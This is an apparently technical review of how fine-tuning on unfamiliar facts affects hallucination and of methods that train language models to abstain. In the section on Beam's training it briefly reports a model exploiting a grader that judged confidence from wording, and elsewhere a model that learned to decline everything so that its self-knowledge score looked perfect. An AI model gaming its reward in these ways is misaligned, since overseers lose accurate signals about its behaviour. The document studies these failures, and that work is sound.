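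Even training on MaybeKnown facts alone caused some forgetting. About 9% of the questions that Qwen2 had known best fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown after the first stage, whereas none fell that far when the researchers repeated the sorting without training. For LLaMA3, trained in the same way, the figure was 1%. The study measured accuracy but not abstention or confidence, so it does not show whether staged training affects fabrication on questions the model still cannot answer.

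### How unfamiliar examples shape later answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the habit that Schulman and Goldberg were worried about. A model may fail to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can still reduce its average loss by learning which responses are common among them. The best such response, or mixture of responses, is

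P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples, L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. P does not depend on the question, so it is a blind guess informed by the targets of those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever it received an unfamiliar question.

They first tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the options A to D. In another, they were always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first set approached 25% for each option, and those from the model trained on the second approached 50% each for B and C.

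For short trivia answers, they judged how unfamiliar a question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They then compared three training sets:

- All the questions had correct answers. The trained model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- Unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as the answer. The trained model abstained more as questions became less familiar.
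- The same number of "I don't know" answers went to randomly chosen questions. The trained model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The comparison between the last two sets shows that adding examples of abstention works only if the examples match what the particular model does not know.

The experiment shows that training on the same unfamiliar questions can lead a model to either fabricate or abstain, depending on the answers paired with them. It does not show how much fabrication these questions cause compared with leaving them out, because all three sets included them.

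Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling with their half-Unknown training set. From their published accuracy and answer rates, we can calculate what happened to every 100 test questions:

| Label on Unknown examples | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
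| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones, so it would improve the score if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points. Relabelling also prevented wrong answers from increasing with longer training. The researchers did not report abstention by category, so the lost right answers could have been mainly about facts the model partly knew or facts it knew well.

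Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone does not prevent guessing. They trained one model with a reward of 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A second model had the same rewards, except that abstaining scored 0. If a model knows nothing about a four-option question, a guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining under the first rule but worse under the second. Under the second rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right. As the questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second abstained more.

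These experiments weaken Goldberg's claim that reinforcement learning is necessary. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain if developers first find out which questions it cannot answer, and reinforcement learning can teach it to guess if the reward is badly chosen.

Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, can also make mistakes on unfamiliar material. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. A model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, right or wrong, if all the unfamiliar examples in its training had correct answers, and low scores if they all had incorrect ones.

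For long texts such as biographies, developers often rely on a reward model because checking every claim by hand would be too slow. Kang and colleagues found that reward scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, probably because high scores for unsupported claims encourage the model to add more of them, while low scores encourage it to leave claims out. They therefore built "conservative" reward models designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar material. Training with these produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with ordinary reward models.

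### Overconfidence before fine-tuning begins

A model can be overconfident about unfamiliar names before anyone fine-tunes it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, usually with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The wording varied between biographies of the same person, so the researchers could test whether the model had learned the facts and not just the wording.

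The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. It then stopped improving for a while as it developed the attention patterns it needed to look up facts by name. Finally, it learned which values belonged to which person.

The researchers also tested the models on people who had not appeared in training. For such a person, a model does best by giving each value a probability equal to its overall frequency. If there are 100 equally common universities, for example, it should give each one 1%, which results in an average loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that instead gives 90% to one university and divides the rest evenly among the others has an average loss of about 6.8. A loss above 4.6 in this example is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

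This overconfidence appeared as soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals. Learning to associate names with particular facts seems to have made the models produce particular facts for new names too. Their confidence was still lower for new people than for familiar ones, so it partly reflected what they had learned.

These results suggest that training on unfamiliar answers is not the only cause of confident fabrication. But the effect could be weaker in ordinary language models. Zucchet and colleagues used a fixed group of people in pretraining, so training never penalised the models for being overconfident about someone new. Ordinary text keeps introducing new names, so training on it penalises confident wrong guesses about them.

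A model fine-tuned on new people lost much of its knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps and learned very little about the new ones. It lost more when there were more new people, and it learned about them only with longer training. Including biographies of the original people in the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this loss.

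The attention patterns stayed almost unchanged, so the model had not lost its method of looking up facts. The researchers reproduced the effect in a tiny network that had no attention and only stored associations. They conclude that new facts mainly disrupt the associations stored in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

### Separating forgetting, guessing and overconfidence

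Fine-tuning on new facts can harm a model in three ways. It can make the model forget facts, make it answer questions it would previously have declined, or make it more confident without changing its answers. An invented example with 100 questions shows why they need separate measurements:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average confidence in its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
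| After forgetting | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| After learning to guess | 42 | 48 | 10 | 47% |
| After becoming overconfident | 40 | 20 | 40 | 90% |

On an ordinary accuracy test, forgetting would lower the score, guessing would raise it slightly, and overconfidence would not show up. The hallucination rate rises with both forgetting and guessing, so it cannot distinguish them. Confidence matches accuracy in every row except the last, where the model is miscalibrated.

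In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the model already answered every question, so the extra errors must have come from worse recall, not a greater willingness to answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to produce answers without drawing on its knowledge, which would explain why recall also got worse on other kinds of question. But the findings of Zucchet and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that the new facts disrupted the old ones.

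The passage-completion test that Calderon and colleagues used could help decide between these explanations. If a fine-tuned model can still complete the passage leading up to a fact but can no longer answer a direct question about it, the model has kept the fact and become worse at recalling it. If it fails at both, it has probably lost the fact.

The evidence that models learn a habit of guessing comes mainly from Kang and colleagues, whose models changed how often they abstained. This result is about the kind of response a model gives, not its confidence in that response. Together, the studies support the claim that training on unfamiliar facts can increase false answers, but they give much less support to the claim that it makes those answers more confident.

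### Adding knowledge and calibration together

A framework from February 2026, *Know More, Know Clearer*, tries to add facts and then correct the model's confidence. Its sorting by accuracy and uncertainty gives three groups of questions: mastered, confused (roughly the partly known ones) and missing. The researchers then use Wikipedia passages to write different training examples for each group:

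- For missing facts, the examples teach basic definitions and facts.
- For confused facts, they clarify the question or divide it into smaller ones.
- For mastered facts, they add comparisons and related ideas.

After one pass of fine-tuning on these examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning. This rewards right answers and includes an extra term that makes the model's word probabilities more concentrated when an answer is right and more spread out when it is wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over 11 sets of questions was:

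| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the sorted examples | 29.2% |
| Sorted examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 43.9% |
| Sorted examples, then reinforcement learning with the confidence term | 45.0% |
| A second round of both stages | 48.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the confidence term added only about one point. Leaving out the sorted examples lowered the single-round result from 45.0% to 42.9%, so adding knowledge helped, but it accounted for only part of the total improvement.

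The researchers also removed one group of examples at a time. Without the confused group, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 29.2% to 28.2%, the largest drop of the three. They conclude that resolving confusion is especially valuable, but two thirds of that drop came from a single set of questions. On the other ten sets, removing either the confused group or the missing group lowered accuracy by about 0.35 points on average. Examples about missing facts therefore helped here, which is compatible with the earlier finding that short training on unfamiliar facts does little harm.

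Calibration error also fell. Across models, it was generally highest on the sets the model knew least about and lowest on those it knew best, with no peak in the middle. This pattern does not fit the idea that calibration is worst with partial knowledge, although sorting the sets by model performance tends to produce it.

On a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the full method attempted 63% of the answerable ones and recognised more unanswerable ones than the original model did. A competing method declined 98% of both kinds, so it had learned to refuse without telling them apart. But an unanswerable question differs from one whose answer the model does not know. The study also does not compare fabrication before and after adding the new facts, so it cannot show whether its method of adding them is safe.

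### Practical choices and their costs

If the purpose of fine-tuning is to teach a style or format, early stopping is the easiest precaution. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, stopping early on a natural mixture of questions gave almost the same accuracy as training only on MaybeKnown facts (43.5% against 43.6%), without sorting the questions. However, accuracy may peak at different times on different tasks, so a single stopping point may not suit them all. Early stopping also leaves most of the unfamiliar facts unlearned, so it is unsuitable when the purpose is to teach those facts.

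Removing Unknown examples lets a developer train for longer with less damage, but the developer has to find them first. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to label their questions for one model. For long texts, the developer would also have to check individual claims, because one answer can combine familiar and unfamiliar facts. Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know" requires the same sorting and also causes the model to withhold some right answers.

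Developers who train a small model on a larger model's answers should sort the questions by what the small model knows. Goldberg points out that copying the larger model's answers can lead the small model to make things up when only the larger model knew the facts. It can also lead the small model to decline questions that only it could have answered.

Looking up new facts for each question avoids changing the model's weights. In *Know More, Know Clearer*, retrieving Wikipedia passages raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on PopQA from 14.5% to 43.4%, while fine-tuning on the sorted examples raised it only to 16.1%. The comparison gives retrieval an advantage because the fine-tuning data came from other sets of questions. Retrieval also requires a search for every question and can make answers worse. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy on one question set from 63.0% to 55.1%.

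If the facts have to be in the model's weights, the developer can mix in examples of facts the model already knows and retest those facts during training. This uses more computation, and results from Zucchet and colleagues suggest that mixing in known facts will only partly prevent forgetting. The developer should also test abstention and confidence on facts the model still doesn't know, because a model can learn every new fact in its training set and still become worse at recognising which facts it hasn't learned.

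## Training a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to find questions it gets wrong and fine-tune it to decline them. The labels are clear for facts the model always or never recalls, but the label for a partly known fact depends on whether the model happened to recall it when tested.

### Relabelling wrong answers

The basic recipe comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*:

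1. Ask the model every question in a training set once.
2. Compare each answer with the correct one.
3. Keep the correct answer as the training target if the model was right, and use "I don't know" if it was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

Later researchers usually mean this version when they refer to R-Tuning. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments instead kept the correct answer to every question and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Users then get a tentative answer, but the model also trains on answers it did not know, which can do harm if training runs too long. They made only one pass through the data, which should limit that harm.

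To test transfer, they trained on half the subjects in a question set and tested on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is mostly right and more confident in its right answers. With LLaMA-13B, the method scored 77.3 on new subjects in a set of factual questions, compared with 64.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. With the smaller LLaMA-7B, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 74.6 against 78.1. Both models date from 2023.

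Suppose the training set includes two questions about Ilse Marwick, the invented painter: "Where was Ilse Marwick born?" and "What is Ilse Marwick's birthplace?" Each time, the model has a 30% chance of answering Graz, which is right, and otherwise says Vienna. If it answers Graz to the first question and Vienna to the second, the recipe trains it to answer the first and decline the second, though its knowledge is the same for both. The chance that the two questions get opposite labels is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. For a fact the model gets right 98% of the time, the chance is about 4%.

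These labels are noisy but still useful. Over many facts like this one, 70% of the targets would be "I don't know", and training loss would be lowest if the model gave that response a probability of 70%. A model that always picks its most probable response would then decline. With enough examples, the recipe therefore teaches a model to decline roughly when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Under the answering rule described earlier, that is the best policy only if a wrong answer loses one point.

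A developer who wants a 75% threshold could ask each question many times and relabel it if fewer than 75% of the answers are right. This would also make opposite labels less common. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that sampled ten answers to each question, ranked the questions by how much their answers disagreed, and marked the more uncertain half "unsure". This generally raised average precision, but the method would mark a wrong answer "sure" if the model gave it every time.

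### Leaving out ambiguous examples

Another response to noisy labels is to train only on clear cases. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, call their method GeoDe. They first asked a model 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and marked its answers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether it will answer correctly. If x is the list of numbers describing that state at the end of the question, the probe's prediction is

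P(right) = σ(w·x + b)

where w and b are learned and σ turns any number into a probability. The prediction is 50% wherever w·x + b = 0, which forms a flat boundary between "known" and "unknown" states. The distance of a question from this boundary is

d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The researchers computed this distance for the rest of the training questions, about 77,000, and kept the quarter farthest from the boundary. They left the correct answers in place for questions on the known side and replaced the answers with "I don't know" for those on the unknown side. A second version of the method uses the model's internal state after it has answered.

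They scored each model on two tasks: correctly answering questions it had got right before fine-tuning, and declining those it had got wrong. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so it is low if either is low. Llama 3 8B trained only on TriviaQA, but the researchers tested it on three other sets as well:

| Training method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
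|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Probe's labels, nothing left out | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

On TriviaQA, about half of GeoDe's advantage over R-Tuning came from using the probe's labels and half from leaving out ambiguous questions. With Qwen3-8B, using the probe's labels alone lowered the score from 75.0 to 73.3, while the full method raised it to 77.6. Qwen's gains on the other three datasets were between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

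Further tests with Qwen support the idea that clear examples are more useful. Training on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary gave a score of 77.6, compared with 74.6 for the middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% lowered the score to 68.1, while keeping the farthest 75% gave 75.4.

In the most direct test of partly known facts, the researchers asked each question ten times, without using a probe, and trained only on those the model always got right or always got wrong. This method scored 76.2, about one point more than R-Tuning and between the two versions of GeoDe (77.6 and 75.6). Leaving out partly known facts therefore seems to help only a little.

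A model trained this way may not learn what to do with the facts left out. Suppose every remaining training question concerns a fact the model gets right at least 95% of the time or at most 5% of the time. A model that declines below 20% confidence and one that declines below 80% would both fit this data perfectly. The model can learn from these examples which signals indicate knowledge, but not how confident it should be before it answers.

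The test results don't show whether GeoDe helps with ambiguous questions, because An and colleagues don't score those questions separately. They also label each test question from a single attempt, so a partly known fact counts as known or unknown by chance. GeoDe's whole advantage could come from questions that were already fairly clear.

The method may also leave out important errors about partly known subjects. As described earlier, a LLaMA model trained to refuse questions where its errors resembled recall refused only 33% of new questions of that kind, against 82% where the errors were closer to blind guesses. GeoDe drops questions with recall-like errors if a probe rates them as ambiguous, and trains the model to answer them if the probe places them far on the known side.

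This weakness may show up in tests on questions with no valid answer. Qwen declined 94.5% of questions about invented things when trained with GeoDe, compared with 78.2% when trained with R-Tuning. With either method, it declined about 68% of questions with false premises about familiar things. An and colleagues suggest that familiar concepts create an illusion of knowledge, but spotting a false premise is a different skill from noticing a missing fact. Llama's results were almost the same with both methods on both kinds of question.

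GeoDe can also make a model too cautious. In another test, the researchers gave the model passages that contained the answers. Out of 100 questions, the results were:

| Training method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.8 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 27.2 |
| Probe's labels, nothing left out | 67.3 | 13.0 | 19.7 |
| GeoDe | 51.5 | 9.2 | 39.3 |

When a wrong answer loses one point, GeoDe scored 42.3 here, almost the same as the untrained model and less than R-Tuning's 49.2. It removed about 20 wrong answers but also about 20 right ones. The version that reads the model's state after the answer scored 46.6, still less than R-Tuning.

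The mixture of training examples also affects how cautious a model is. When An and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed but raised the share that had answers, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They conclude that fine-tuning of this kind cannot eliminate both hallucination and needless refusals.

### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to label a question known or unknown in advance. The model answers or declines, and the reward depends on what happened. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use these rewards for a threshold t:

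| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 − t |
| Abstention | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −t |

This is the earlier answering rule on a different scale, with t again as the threshold. The model can attempt a partly known question many times, so its average reward reflects its chance of being right, whereas R-Tuning labels the question after one attempt.

The difficulty is that a model must sometimes abstain before training can reward it for abstaining. In the usual methods, the model gives several responses to the same question, and training compares each response's reward with the average of the others. Suppose one of eight responses is an abstention, three are right and four are wrong. The other seven have an average reward of 3/7 − t, so the abstention beats them by

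0 − (3/7 − t) = t − 3/7

This is +0.22 at a threshold of 65%, so training makes abstention more likely, but below 43% it is negative and training has the opposite effect.

But if all eight responses are answers, a right answer earns exactly one point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold. Training then pushes the model towards right answers but not towards declining to answer.

### Abstention training in a production model

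The AI company Reflection had to solve this problem for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model rarely abstained at first, so the developers started by fine-tuning it on examples, about two thirds of them abstentions. To choose the examples, they sampled an earlier version of Beam 16 times on each question. They took abstentions from questions it never got right and answers from questions it never got wrong. Like GeoDe, this step left out questions that got both right and wrong answers.

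For reinforcement learning, Reflection discarded questions whose 16 responses all earned the same reward, since equal rewards don't show which responses are better. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. Partly known facts tend to produce mixed results, so this selection probably kept many questions that GeoDe would have dropped.

The rewards were 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at 50%. Reflection had first tried five reward levels, with separate rewards for confident and hedged answers. The model learned to exploit this because its grader, a language model, inferred confidence from wording. The final scheme counted a hedged answer as an abstention, partly to avoid teaching the model to refuse outright in other situations where a tentative answer would be useful.

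Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy stayed roughly stable on the questions that Reflection classed as known. The benefit came from fewer wrong answers, not new knowledge. To check how the effect varied with prior knowledge, the developers grouped 117 held-out questions by how often the model had been right in 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. With so few questions, the results for each group are only rough estimates.

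The training also reduced how often longer reasoning led Beam to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Before reinforcement learning, when Beam reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it declined after brief reasoning. Afterwards, the figure was 12%.

Reflection also used AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose index is based on right answers, errors and abstentions. Beam learned from two specialised models. The one trained for coding and reasoning scored 0.2, the one whose training included abstention scored 10.7, and Beam itself scored 11.3. The two specialised models differed in many other ways, so the abstention training may not explain the whole gap between them.

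A single index can also hide how a model reached its score. Reflection notes that a model makes confident errors if it abstains too little and becomes safe but unhelpful if it abstains too much. But Reflection's comparison of Beam with other companies' models gives only the index, which doesn't show how many useful answers Beam withholds.

### A trained policy or a separate filter

A developer could leave the answering model alone and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B. They trained twelve copies by reinforcement learning, in four variants, on 504 trivia questions each. They also tried two filters on the original model's answers:

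- The simple filter used P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, corrected with 500 further questions.
- The learned selector was a copy of the model with a small set of extra trained parameters. It learned to predict whether an answer was right from 8,000 examples, made up of four answers to each of 2,000 questions.

They tested every method at thresholds of 65% and 85% and averaged the results. The score is the average reward per question under the scheme above:

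| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | TriviaQA score | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

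Overall, the learned selector answered more trivia questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. At the 65% threshold, the two answered about the same share of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for the filter. Most of the difference in the share answered came from the 85% threshold, where the filter let through only two answers out of 2,000.

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced guessing, but the ranking of its four variants changed from run to run. It also barely taught the model to respond to the stated threshold. In the best variant, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered by only two percentage points. The drop was about the same in a variant whose reward did not depend on the stated threshold.

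These results do not show that filters are always better. The selector learned from four times as many questions, and the reinforcement learning runs were tiny compared with a large developer's. In earlier runs, Terven and colleagues did find a clear benefit from giving wrong answers a lower reward than abstentions. On trivia, this training led to a score 0.167 higher than training that gave both a reward of zero.

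The selector may have an advantage on partly known facts because it judges a question and an answer together. If the model sometimes answers Graz and sometimes Vienna, the training data can label Graz right and Vienna wrong without contradiction. The selector could then learn to accept right answers and reject wrong ones to the same question. The study does not report results by knowledge level, so it is unknown whether the selector does this.

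Neither approach transferred well. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, every trained method and filter scored below a model that always abstains. The selector still ranked answers better than the simple filter there, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But the researchers had used trivia questions to convert its scores into probabilities, and those probabilities were too high for Natural Questions.

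Grading by exact matching made the results look worse than they were. The researchers reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so this is not an overall error rate. After they corrected the reviewed answers, the selector's score on Natural Questions rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was worth it.

### Training self-knowledge

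Another approach trains the model to report whether it knows an answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model in two separate conversations. The model answered the question in one and said yes or no to whether it knew the answer in the other. It earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matched whether the answer was right.

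Both points are necessary because when the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. It could then truthfully say that it knew none of the answers, which made its self-knowledge look perfect.

The training method, an evolution strategy, makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. It scores each copy and moves the original's weights towards the changes that scored well. Because it scores each copy as a whole, the reward can combine what a copy does in two separate conversations.

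Park and colleagues measured discrimination with a statistic from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is how often the model answers yes when its answer is right, and F is how often it answers yes when its answer is wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that answers yes for 80% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of 0.84. A model that answers yes equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0.

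Training on trivia raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 0.87, so much of the improvement did not depend on the evolution strategy. When a prompt not used in training allowed the model to reply "I don't know", it answered correctly or declined appropriately on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

On other sets of questions, the model became better at separating what it knew from what it didn't, but it did not adjust how often it said yes. On Natural Questions, its d′ rose from 0.34 to 0.84, but the share of its yes-or-no answers that were correct fell from 83% to 62%. Always saying no would have been correct on 77% of the questions. As with Terven and colleagues' selector, the model's ranking of questions transferred better than its cut-off for saying yes.

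One experiment by Park and colleagues comes close to testing a partly known subject. They taught a smaller Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. The model answered 51% of the fictional questions correctly, and its d′ on them rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the model was checking its knowledge instead of relying on familiar names.

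Their other figures make this doubtful. The model's yes or no was correct on only 48.97% of the questions, and always saying no would have been correct on 48.91%. Those numbers are compatible with a d′ of 0.65 only if the model said yes to roughly one question in a thousand. If so, it wrongly denied knowing the answer to about half the questions, and the improvement in d′ depends on a handful of replies.

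Park and colleagues report that R-Tuning lowered a model's d′ from 0.44 to −0.24, even as its average precision rose from 15% to 93%. But judging from the published figures, the model again almost never said yes, so the drop in d′ is weak evidence that R-Tuning damaged its self-knowledge. The model's accuracy also fell from 43% to 21%, which is a more serious sign of harm.

### Removing recall from pretraining

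A developer could try to avoid partial knowledge by building a model that knows very few facts and relies on documents instead. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, did this by replacing names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The model could still learn grammar and reasoning, but had little chance to connect facts with particular people or places. When someone uses the model, software replaces names in their question and documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

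The researchers trained pairs of small models, one on ordinary text and one on the altered text. For a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Measure | Ordinary text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled without a document | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Score on Natural Questions with search results | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Natural Questions declined with search results | 11% | 19% |
| Score on TriviaQA with search results | 52.8 | 63.4 |
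| TriviaQA questions declined with search results | 10% | 17% |

The model with almost no factual knowledge declined more often and still scored higher, so its extra caution seems to have done little harm. Its confidence was also more useful when it answered from a document, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.76. Cohen and colleagues then trained five pairs of models to abstain by relabelling wrong answers, much as in R-Tuning. On average, 74% of the answers from the models with replaced names were right, compared with 53% for the ordinary models.

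Placeholders may explain part of this. If an answer contains a placeholder that is not in the question or document, the software has no name to restore, so the model has less opportunity to name a famous person it remembers from training. The model also needs a document for almost every factual question. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately for each test, so the results do not show how well a model's abstention carries over to a new task.

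Such a model could still face a version of the original problem. A document may contain some facts about a person but not the one the user wants, and the model must notice what is missing. When the search failed to find the right passage, the model trained with placeholders did better than the ordinary one but was still imperfect, scoring 62.7 compared with 54.3.

The experiment could have tested the hypothesis more directly. Without documents, the ordinary model partly knows many subjects and the other model knows almost nothing, so the hypothesis predicts that the other model should find it easier to abstain. Cohen and colleagues measured how many facts each model could recall without documents, but not how often it declined to answer.

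## Setting the threshold and judging the result

Once a developer has a confidence signal, they need to choose the threshold below which the model abstains. If the confidence were perfectly calibrated, the penalty for a wrong answer would determine the threshold. Real signals are often badly calibrated, so it is safer to test thresholds on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used to train the model or the signal.

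### Choosing a threshold on held-out questions

Conformal abstention chooses the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. If α is the highest acceptable share, the procedure is:

1. Put n held-out questions to the model, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
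2. For each possible threshold, count W, the number of wrong answers with confidence at or above it.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The lowest threshold that passes gives the fewest abstentions. Adding 1 to both counts treats the next user's question as one the model will answer wrongly. With 1,000 held-out questions and a limit of 5%, W can be at most 49. With the same limit and fewer than 19 questions, even W = 0 fails the test, so the model has to decline every question.

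The guarantee holds even when confidence is poorly calibrated, but a poor signal leads to more abstentions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used agreement between sampled answers as their signal, which they acknowledge misses high-confidence errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample for 6% of questions, this method can meet a 5% error limit only by abstaining on every question.

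The guarantee requires the held-out questions and users' questions to be interchangeable, as if drawn at random from the same pool. A threshold chosen on easy questions can fail on harder ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used TriviaQA questions to correct the P(True) signal of 12 versions of small open models, and kept only answers with a corrected signal above 75%. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, this policy answered 29% of questions and scored worse than abstaining on every question. When Moon swapped the two question sets, the policy abstained too often.

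Grading mistakes on the held-out questions also weaken the guarantee. The guarantee holds only on average over the held-out sets a developer might have drawn, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with high probability for the set actually used.

A limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions can still allow very unreliable answers. A model that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% limit. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the chance of being right *when the model answers* is more useful, since anyone can see whether it answered. Their bound is

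P(right, given an answer) ≥ s × r / (c + 1/(n + 1))

where r is the share of held-out questions the model gets right, s is the share of those right answers that pass the threshold, and c is coverage. If 600 of 1,000 held-out answers are right, and a threshold keeps half of all the answers and 80% of the right ones, the bound is about 96%. However, the proof treats r as the model's true accuracy, when it is only an estimate from the held-out questions. The bound also depends on how good the signal is. In tests on six question sets, their best signal gave an average of 75% right answers, so a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

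### How easy questions can hide errors

Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of a model's answers to be wrong. The developer has used one set of questions to sort subjects by how much the model knows about them, and tests the model on 1,000 others. In this invented example, the last column shows how many of the declined questions the model gets right when it has to answer:

| Subjects | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers | Right answers withheld |
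|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 700 | 665 | 7 | 28 | 1% | 20 |
| Partly known | 200 | 66 | 54 | 80 | 45% | 30 |
| Barely known | 100 | 2 | 8 | 90 | 80% | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 733 | 69 | 198 | 8.6% | 53 |

The model meets the target, with 8.6% of its answers wrong. But on partly known subjects 45% of its answers are wrong, and those subjects account for 54 of the 69 errors. The many easy questions about well-known subjects lower the overall error rate.

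This can happen because the limit applies to the average answer, while the answering rule described earlier applies to each question separately and requires a 90% chance of being right when a wrong answer loses 9 points. With that penalty, the model meets its error target but scores only 112 points in total. It would score 602 if it simply declined every question about partly known and barely known subjects.

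The average also depends on the mix of questions. If users ask 400 questions about well-known subjects, 500 about partly known ones and 100 about barely known ones, and the model behaves the same way within each group, about 21% of its answers will be wrong.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in three small open models answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers changed the mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the error limit within groups in up to 47% of trials.

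Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, such as a subject area or a level of difficulty within it. They accept a threshold only if an upper confidence limit on the group's error rate is below the target. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, a developer needs the model to answer at least 29 labelled questions without a mistake. Testing several groups at once requires more questions, because each extra test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

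On a set of school science questions, separate thresholds removed all violations in 500 trials for two of the three models. The share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. When the researchers stopped grouping by difficulty, violations returned to 11%. On a harder set, one of these two models declined every question and the other still exceeded the limit slightly.

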